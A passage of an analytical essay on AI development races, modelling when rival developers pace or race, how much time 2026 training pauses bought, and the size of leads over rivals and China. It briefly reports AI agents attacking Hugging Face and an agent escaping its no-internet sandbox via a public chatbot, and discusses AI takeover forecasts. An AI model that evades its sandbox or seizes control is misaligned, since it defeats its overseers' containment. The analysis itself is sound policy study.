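The result requires r to be larger than a, and safety to advance at more than half of full speed. These conditions are demanding, and the example used so far meets neither. If r were 1, the fraction would be 38%, but a firm with a discount rate that high values a dollar of profit next year at only 37 cents today. Also, if no length of pause improves on the racing payoff, the guarantee is no better than that payoff. It therefore gives little reassurance to a company whose profits rise steeply with capability.

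### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Pacing holds in the model because a rival can respond immediately when a firm breaks away. Companies often use AI models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a breakaway until much later. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assumed that a new AI model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, after a fixed lag of L years. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then match the firm's speed but never catches up.

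At a hazard rate of 15%, breaking away is worth

10 − 6e^(−L/10)

If a developer starts racing while its rival paces, its payoff depends on the lag, L, before the rival races too. With no lag the payoff is 4, the same as when both race from the start. With a very long lag it approaches 10, the payoff from racing while the rival keeps pacing. It equals 5, the value of pacing, when L is about 1.8 years, so pacing cannot last if the lag is longer. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on the danger.

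| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 12% | 0.7 years |
| 15% | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Racing is an equilibrium at every lag, including those where pacing is also an equilibrium. Secrecy does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because a small hidden lead is then enough to tempt them to race.

This complicates the case for delaying a release as a safety measure. A company that delays a release and says nothing about its internal progress lengthens the lag before rivals learn of that progress, and gives them less reason to trust its restraint. It could avoid this by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and report on models before release. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can lead closely matched rivals to cut back on safety.

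The calculation may understate the problem. In the model, a hidden system does nothing until its release, but a real company can use it to build the next one. A secret lead could then grow faster than (1 − g)L, and an accident could happen before any rival knew the system existed.

### When waiting brings knowledge

Rivals may also wait because they expect to learn how to use a technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that cannot control how fast they learn but can choose when to deploy the technology. Each state moves by chance through three levels of knowledge. Until it reaches the third, where the technology is safe, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

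Suppose two states are level and both intend to wait for the safe version. A disaster costs each of them 1 and a rival's victory costs e, the enmity between them. Each will win half the time, so each expects to lose e/2. Now let one of them try a risky version that settles the race with probability s, either by winning or by causing a disaster, and let d be the chance of disaster. Its expected loss becomes d + (1 − s) × e/2. Waiting is at least as good when

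d ≥ s × e/2

If an attempt has a 50% chance of settling the race and e is 0.2, a 5% chance of disaster is enough to keep both states waiting. If e is 0.6, the chance of disaster must be at least 15%, so more hostile states will accept more danger to avoid losing.

Whether a leader waits depends on what it expects to happen after the other side catches up. If it expects both states to deploy only cautious versions at that point, it has less to lose from giving up its lead and is more willing to wait. Letting the other side catch up can also make the world safer. A hostile laggard that is too far behind to win by careful means, but capable enough to gamble, may deploy the most powerful version it has. Once it has caught up, it can achieve the same performance with a weaker version that it understands better. But a laggard with no real chance of winning may not compete at all until a leader's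 delay brings it closer.

More safety knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions when the chance of disaster from each attempt is below about 17%, but neither does when it is above about 20%. Safety research that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would lead both states to deploy those versions, making a disaster more likely overall. Time gained by slowing down could therefore backfire if it improved safety only modestly, though a large improvement would still reduce the risk.

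*The IAEA Solution* describes a related race in which rivals can sometimes make a pact that needs no outside enforcement. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the gap between the two sides.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop, after which they can never restart. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point at which a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

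The limit can come very late. In an example with the earlier values for profits, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and rises e-fold every two and a half years. A firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard rate reaches a, or 50%, which takes four years. The chance of disaster by then is 63%. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard rate reaches a − b, or 20%, which takes 1.7 years and carries a 22% chance of disaster. Neither firm stops this early on its own, because the other would continue and take some of its profits.

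Matters are worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. In an example with a hazard rate of 100% a year, racing forever can be an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 years. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first, which makes the race a war of attrition.

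A lack of trust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. In the same example, faster news is first harmful and then helpful.

- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, two willing firms can stop together at the start, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster.
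- If it takes less than about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on a willing rival to follow.

Faster news hurts at first because a firm then loses little by continuing until the other has proved that it will stop. If both firms do this, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine restraint that a larger improvement would support. The required trust is so low only because the technology in the example is so dangerous. At a hazard rate of 60%, even with instant news, stopping first would be worthwhile only if there were at least a 13% chance that the rival was willing to stop.

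The race has a definite limit only if firms cannot resume after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could prolong the race beyond that limit, but could also support an earlier and safer stop. A conditional pause could have either effect, because the threat to resume gives the rival a reason to join but may also make it doubt that the pause will last.

The result also changes if danger remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then has reason to continue unless the hazard rate is rising quickly relative to its present level. Suppose r is 0.1 and the hazard rate rises by five percentage points a year. A firm whose profits grow by 20% a year from its own progress would stop at a hazard rate of 10% but continue at 40%, because at the higher rate it is less likely to survive long even if it stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a higher hazard encourages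 restraint because safety research will eventually remove the danger.

### Two careful firms and a known danger

Competition among more firms could make pacing much harder to sustain. If two firms held back and a third raced, the third would soon move the frontier beyond the threshold by itself. The first two would lose profits and still face the danger. *Racing to Ruin* extends its limit on the race to any number of firms if each immediately sees the others stop, but this result does not cover firms that can resume.

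The model's modest benefit from a failed slowdown depends on the assumption that both firms are equally careful, which removes the replacement effect. Under that assumption, a leader that slowed for a year and then resumed racing beside the follower lowered the chance of disaster within ten years from 78% to 74%. If the follower were less careful, the hazard rate might rise from 15% to 30% once the follower reached the frontier, and the same slowdown would raise the chance of disaster from 78% to 93%.

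The firms must also agree about the danger. Suppose the true hazard rate is 15%, but one firm believes it is 5%. That firm thinks racing is worth 6.7 years of profits and pacing only 5, so it races. The other firm knows the true rate, but its best response is to race too. Both would pace if they agreed on the true rate, but one sceptic is enough to prevent it. Better monitoring cannot solve this, since each firm already sees exactly what the other is doing. Well-informed people also disagree in practice, as Amodei and Lifland do about how long it will take to make AI safe. Such uncertainty also makes it hard to pace along a threshold, because nobody knows where the threshold is.

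Perhaps the most important simplification is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real companies decide how much of their computing power goes to safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 4% on other research, including safety. In their slower version, the shares are 19% and 11%. If a shift like this raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, racing would stop being an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 15%, leaving only pacing. But some safety research needs advanced models to study, as Bostrom assumed in the case for building quickly and then waiting. If a pause in capabilities also slowed that research, the threshold would take longer to catch up, and each firm would have less reason to wait for it.

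## How much time one slowdown buys, and what the time is worth

When a company stops training AI for a month, it usually delays the frontier by less than a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week postponement at Anthropic, announced in November 2026, will delay dangerous AI by only two or three days. The value of such a delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger in the meantime.

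### Why a month's stop buys less than a month

If the leading AI developer is two months ahead and pauses for three months, it delays the frontier by only two months, because its closest follower has caught up by then and keeps advancing. The delay is somewhat longer if the follower depends on the leader's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

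A company's own research also continues unless the company stops it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguished halting only the largest training runs from also halting small-scale capability research. If a company halts only the large runs, its researchers keep testing ideas on small models while new chips arrive. The next large run then starts with better methods and more computing power than the postponed one would have had.

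The company mainly loses the help that the postponed model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 5% faster, six weeks without it sets the company's research back by about 5% of 42 days, or two days.

Withholding a finished model from research slows progress without stopping it, because people, older models and computing power remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

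(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If withholding the newest model reduces effective labour by 20%, progress slows by 12%.

Waiting before using each new model delays the frontier more than a single postponement does, because the loss recurs with every model. Suppose each model makes research 50% faster than the one before. A company that waits 14 days does work in that time that it could have done in a little over nine days with the new model, so it loses almost five days. Over six generations, the waits add up to 84 days and the company loses 28.

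### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI first stopped some of its training in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. In mid-August OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. So did other research and work on products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

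That August OpenAI also slowed the development of a model called Astra because early evidence suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and stopped running its most capable trained models altogether. Researchers can't use those models while they are stopped, so this probably slows progress more per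 day than postponing a training run. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed by 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access. The pause therefore lasted about a month at most, though Condon reported that OpenAI expected to need others.

Lotz reported in November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, and that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period as an experiment. That commitment covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research from the first day (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

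### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to calculate what Anthropic's steps would achieve. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the growth of effective compute depends on trends in computing power and human labour, and on how far AI has automated AI research. Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. A waiting period weakens this loop because each improvement reaches the researchers later.

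Lifland reported estimates for two milestones. The first is an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

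The estimates for a 14-day wait assume that it continues throughout AI's takeover of AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as a trial. The estimates for a 60–90 day wait, which Amodei has proposed requiring by law, assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland called that assumption generous. In the forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks causes a delay of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

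Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results resemble Lifland's but don't confirm them, since both come from the same model.

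All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than it had with its previous model, largely because it now expected less help from AI before that point. A waiting period also achieves less when AI helps less, because researchers lose little by waiting for a model that would not have helped them much.

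METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, restricting that computing power is a more promising way to slow progress than METR's estimate suggests. Larsen and Dean expect automated AI research to bring a rapid acceleration. They roughly estimated that limiting companies to spending 15% of their computing power on capability research from January 2027 would delay that acceleration by a year.

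If Anthropic waits alone, its lead also limits how far the wait can delay the frontier.

### Whether a year or two is enough

The case for slowing AI development depends on what people could do with the extra time. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to make sense, and compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they do not. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment.

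Gould and Bostock pointed out that Amodei's proposals would not gain much time, since a 60-day wait adds only about four months. Häggström was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 when he read the 14-day commitment.

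Lifland wants many years of slowdown, and does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei and Lifland may disagree partly because they want to reduce the risk to different levels. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year. After two years the risk is 5%, a large reduction, but getting it below 0.1% takes almost eight years. They may also disagree about how fast safety research reduces risk. If it removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls only from 20% to about 16% in two years.

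Under the same assumptions, the table shows roughly how many percentage points each shorter delay would take off a 20% risk if safety research continues at its usual pace and rivals do not use up any of the delay.

| Delay | Research halves the risk each year | Research removes a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 weeks | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 126 days | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 |
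| 2 years | 15 | 3.8 |

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces existential risk, so either column could be far off. Still, a delay much too short to make AI safe can be worth its cost. At the value of life that Jones used, lowering the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each person, far more than a person produces in two and a half days. Almost all of that benefit would go to people outside Anthropic, while the company would bear much of the cost.

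### What safety researchers can do with the time

A pause can also delay safety research. When OpenAI tightened security in the summer, it had to stop many experiments with Astra until it had moved them to safer systems. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work, which suggests the stoppage had affected that work too. The September halt to inference would have kept safety researchers from running the most capable models. A waiting period like Anthropic's avoids this problem because it restricts only capability research.

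Advanced models can also reveal dangers that weaker ones don't. OpenAI announced stronger controls on 18 August, after its first pause, but the agent that reached a chatbot a month later exposed a gap in them. Kahn says the escape suggests that the improvements were insufficient. The episode is evidence that researchers learn from testing capable agents, and that the first pause was too short or OpenAI did not use it well enough. But OpenAI might have found the gap without a stronger model, by testing its defences more thoroughly.

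Problems may take longer to find as models improve. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) cited the behaviour of agent swarms, long tasks and models with memory as examples. A few days of testing might reveal none of these problems, so annawang would start with a ten-day wait and possibly extend it to 90. Bova, in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, developed a way to predict how far tests of dangerous abilities will lag behind new systems, and found weaknesses in the usual approach to tracking risks. Extra time would let the tests catch up, but only if developers continue to pay for them.

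Researchers might learn more from a waiting period if the public could use the model during it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that a company should not use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days. Millions of users would try things that a company's own testers would not, but some of those users would be criminals. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because the model might be too good at hacking. Under Patel's rule, a company in that position would have to either release the model or not use it to build its successor.

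Some people argue that safety requires faster progress. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who saw the need to build defences against other AI as the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. A company that pauses alone may have weaker defensive tools when rivals' systems become dangerous. But faster progress also gives attackers better tools. Pachocki himself warned against using the need for defences as an excuse for recklessness.

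Safety research needs computing power as well as time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compared two ways for a company to find more computing power for safety research. The company can use less for serving customers, which doesn't delay new capabilities, or less for capability research, which gives safety research more time before each capability arrives but also keeps the world at each dangerous level of capability for longer.

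In Gan's main example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Giving safety research computing power taken from customers, most of it early on, lowers that to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also cut capability research, so most of the benefit in this model comes from more safety research and little comes from delay. But Gan set a deadline for every capability, so the comparison leaves out delays of many years, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes.

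For the same reason, the value of a slowdown depends on what the company does with the people and chips that the slowdown frees. Irving favours a pause in which a company moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. Moving them also keeps them from joining a rival.

### Stored computing power

Critics of pauses often object that chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, and that a company then uses them all at once when it ends. They call this stockpile an overhang. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's computing power at about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have 10% more computing power after a six-week pause than at the start, 48% more after six months and 120% more after a year.

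If the company then put all of this into one training run, its next model could be far more capable than its last. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study. A fault that might have appeared first in a fairly harmless system could instead appear first in one able to do great damage.

However, an overhang alone does not make dangerous AI arrive sooner than it would have without a pause. After a year's pause, a company has at most the chips it would have had anyway, and probably fewer good ideas, because it lacked newer models to help with its research. It may catch up to where it would have been, but the pause doesn't help it get further. The pause raises the risk only if the sudden jump adds more danger than the extra safety research has removed.

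The company could also resume in stages, testing each slightly stronger model before training the next. This is harder after a failed unilateral pause, because rivals are already ahead and each stage gives them time to extend their lead. The pauses of 2026 were too short for this to become a serious problem. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, OpenAI's computing power would grow by about 6% in four weeks.

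The form of a slowdown also affects how much unused progress builds up during it. annawang would let a company keep training during the waiting period and restrict only the use of new models, because delaying training would let better algorithms accumulate. Larsen and Dean's proposal would move chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. The company could move the chips back later, but it would have fewer new ideas to apply because it had run fewer experiments. Irving's stricter pause, which also covers small-scale capability research, would limit new ideas in the same way, but it cannot prevent other companies from having them.

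Some opponents of a pause expect the opposite of an overhang. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives progress in the short run and that a pause would probably break its momentum, leading to an AI winter, a long period of little funding for the field. Few new chips would then pile up, because there would be little money to buy them. wolajacy considers this a disaster, believing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. For people who mainly want more time, an AI winter would make a pause more effective.

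If one company paused, investment in the industry would probably continue. The company's investors could move their money to its rivals, which could also buy the chips it no longer wanted. The company would then accumulate less computing power, and its rivals more. A country that slows down but keeps its chips is in a better position. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) regards America's ninefold advantage in computing power as its real edge over China, and slowing only research would leave that advantage in place.

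### When early delay is worth less

An early delay gives the world more time before dangerous AI arrives, but it does not give researchers more time with advanced models. If a pause in 2023 had moved every later model back by six months, researchers would have gotten today's models six months later and would have no more time to study them before dangerous ones arrive. A six-month delay now would give researchers more time with today's models.

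A year of delay could reduce risk much more if it comes late. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a year of safety research removes 5% of it when only weak models exist but 50% when advanced models do. An early year then lowers the risk to 19%, and a late year lowers it to 10%. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then hold back relies on such a difference. A waiting period also does little to slow progress early on, when AI does little of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) expect a limit on research computing power to slow progress immediately, and the benefits of waiting periods to be more long-term.

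Early delay is worth more than late delay for preparations that don't depend on advanced models. A legislature can start writing a law, and a company can start securing its data centres, before anyone has built a dangerous system. Such work may take years, so a few months of delay at the end could be too little to finish it.

Saving the delay for later is also risky, because nobody knows when the critical period will begin. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take control of computers across the entire internet within 6–12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6–12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. People who share this forecast have little reason to postpone a slowdown.

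A leader that slows alone has another reason to time the slowdown carefully, because slowing uses up its lead. If a company is two months ahead and stops for two months, its rival catches up. Stopping again later would not delay the frontier unless the company had first regained a lead. It therefore does best to slow down when each month of safety research reduces the danger most, as long as it expects to still be ahead by then.

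## Who builds it if one actor holds back

If a leading company slows down for longer than its lead, another company moves ahead and may build dangerous AI first. The slowdown then reduces existential risk only if the extra time improves safety enough to outweigh any added risk from a different company building the AI.

### A break-even calculation

Take two companies with invented risks. The careful one has a 60% chance of building dangerous AI first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its rival has a 40% chance of being first and carries a 20% risk. The risk to the world is

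0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

If the careful company slows down and its chance of being first falls to 40%, the risk rises to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

To break even, the delay has to bring the risk back down from 16% to 14%, which means cutting each company's risk by an eighth, to 8.75% for the careful company and 17.5% for its rival. If safety research halves the risk every year, the delay has to last about ten weeks. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the delay has to last about 15 months. A company that is two months ahead can't postpone the first dangerous system by 15 months on its own.

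The calculation also assumes that the rival uses the safety research done in the meantime. If the rival ignores it, only the careful company's risk can fall, and it would have to fall by half to break even. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the rival's risk. In each row, the careful company's risk starts at 10% and its chance of being first falls by 20 percentage points.

| Rival's risk | World's risk before | World's risk after | Cut needed if both use the research | Careful company's own risk must fall to, if the rival ignores it |
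|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 20% | 14% | 16% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 18% | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 26% | 34% | 24% | No level is low enough |

A safety improvement of about a quarter, shared by all developers, would offset the added risk of falling behind even a very dangerous rival. But a rival that dangerous would probably ignore other people's safety research, and in that case no delay would be long enough to offset the risk.

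Small slowdowns are much easier to justify. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous AI by two or three days. If research halves the risk each year, a delay that long removes about 0.5% of it. With the 10% and 20% risks above, this would make up for a loss of two thirds of a percentage point in the company's chance of being first. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, it would make up for a loss of only a tenth of a point. Nobody can measure a company's chances that finely, but losing only a few days of progress probably doesn't reduce them much.

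With more than two companies, the effect of one holding back depends on which rivals become more likely to build advanced AI first. Suppose the careful company's AI would carry a 10% risk, and holding back lowers its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If those points go to a company with a 12% risk, the world's risk rises by 0.4 points. If they go to one with a 40% risk, it rises by 6 points. A company just behind the leader will usually gain more than one far behind, so the careful company should worry mainly about its closest followers, which may not be the most reckless companies in the field.

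### When it makes no difference who builds it

The replacement effect disappears if every developer is equally dangerous, as in the first row of the table, so people who think any builder would fail tend to favour stopping. Suppose the careful company would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time and its rival 95%. If stopping shifts 20 percentage points of the chance of being first from the careful company to its rival, the world's risk rises from 92% to 93%. A delay that cut both companies' risk by just over 1% would offset that increase. On this view, the careful company gives up very little by stopping, and everybody gains some time.

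Some supporters of stopping argue that the replacement effect is small even if safety is easy. They reason that no company wants to lose control of its own AI, so if clever AI systems can solve the problem, the leading company will use them to do so. If the problem is too hard for this, Anthropic will fail like everyone else. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a careful company would succeed and a hasty one would not. A careful company has a good reason to stay in the race only if those cases are likely.

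There is little evidence on how likely they are. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay critical of the company, grants that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both points concern today's models, and a company whose current models behave better could still lose control of a much more capable one.

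*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by the AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), treats a company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals as an excuse. Soares notes that heads of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, then say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who joins the race for this reason takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In the calculation, a company shouldn't treat its rivals' risks and the pace of the race as fixed if it could lower them.

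### Spending a lead

A leader can pause without being overtaken if the pause is shorter than its lead. It races until its AI is close to being dangerous, then stops capability work and moves its people and chips to safety research until the nearest rival has almost caught up. This is called "spending" or "burning" a lead. It reduces the risk from the leader's AI and hardly changes the leader's chance of being first.

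By 2023, participants in a debate about pausing AI were calling this idea a surgical pause. Supporters argued that if Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China was two years away, the West should pause for just under two years. They thought the pause should come late because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. A single leading company could in theory do this without any agreement, and OpenAI and DeepMind had both promised something similar, though not everyone believed them. But a leader might not know when it was about to build something dangerous, or how far ahead it was, so supporters advised being conservative about both.

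In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), Aschenbrenner gave a related reason for not pausing yet: the United States had a limited lead over China and could use it only once. He argued that a six-month pause at that time would have accomplished little, because alignment research was going badly and companies would have spent the months preparing a bigger training run. He also worried that raising the alarm over models that were not yet dangerous would make later warnings less credible. He thought a pause might make sense after an AI equivalent of the 9/11 attacks or credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

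Companies that stop together can wait longer. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B, and B is five months ahead of C, which does not take the danger seriously. A can stop alone for only one month before B catches up. If A and B both stop, they have about five months before C catches up with B, and six before it catches up with A. The writer Scott Alexander proposes such a joint pause as a fallback if nobody can negotiate a global one (Alexander, 2026, *Against SURA*). The careful companies would wait until the last moment, study AI on the brink of superintelligence for as long as they were jointly ahead, and release their own system just before the others could. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world where the race continues. He uses "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that careful companies should stop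 at once whatever their rivals do. He objects that this would give up the fallback plan for little or no extra chance of a global pause.

A lead's value depends on how long it lasts and how quickly safety research reduces risk during that time. The table starts from a 10% risk and shows the risk remaining when the lead ends. The last column uses the fastest rate in Bostrom's examples, which applies when researchers already have the finished system to study.

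| Length of lead | Research removes a tenth of the risk each year | Half each year | 70% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 6 months | 9.5% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| 2 years | 8.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The surgical pause proposed in 2023 resembles the scenario in the last row. In November 2026, CA23 expected Anthropic to have less than a month available for such a pause.

CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company's real strategy is to use a lead over its rivals. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause for alignment research, complete the jump to superintelligence, and gamble on a "pivotal act", which means using its own AI to end the danger from everyone else's. The plan includes this gamble because the lead is temporary. If a careful company launches a safe system a week before a careless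 rival launches a dangerous one, being first helps only if the safe system can protect people from the dangerous one.

The leader must also keep its lead while it waits, and a thief who copied its model could erase that lead overnight. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic postponed its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Such a delay shrinks the lead now but may protect what remains.

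Finally, the leader has to go through with the pause. By then it would be weeks or months from an enormous reward, with a rival close behind, and it could still make every argument it had used for racing. Outsiders have little reason to expect a company to pause at that point if it has never slowed down when it had less to lose.

### How long the leads are now

The gaps between the top American companies are short. On 23 October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general capability index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, a model less than eight weeks old. By 11 November, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Anthropic had stopped in October, OpenAI would have led immediately. This fits CA23's estimate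 of less than a month better than it fits any plan that needs half a year.

The gap with China is larger. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies, so comparing open-weight models with closed American ones also gives a rough estimate of China's gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, on which the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute also measured hacking ability, in *Kimi K3.1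 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, November 2026 | American and Chinese models in general | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

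A reasonable current estimate for China is therefore three to seven months, with the shorter end for general ability and the longer end for hacking. The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* applies Mozilla's figure directly to China, but the two gaps need not be equal. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. Chinese companies can hold models back too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, one to two months after the closed model with the same score, but published its weights only on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model came out.

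Another limitation of these estimates is that they measure how long ago American companies were where Chinese ones are now. How long a leader can pause and keep its lead depends on how long its follower would need to reach the leader's present level. In Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open models 4.4 months behind. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, so at that pace they would need only 3.1 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. They would need longer if much of their speed comes from learning from the leader's models.

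The gap can also depend on which ability makes AI dangerous. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. In a test by the British and American governments that July, it scored 32.2% on hacking, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). If the ability to do AI research matters most, neither comparison measures the relevant gap.

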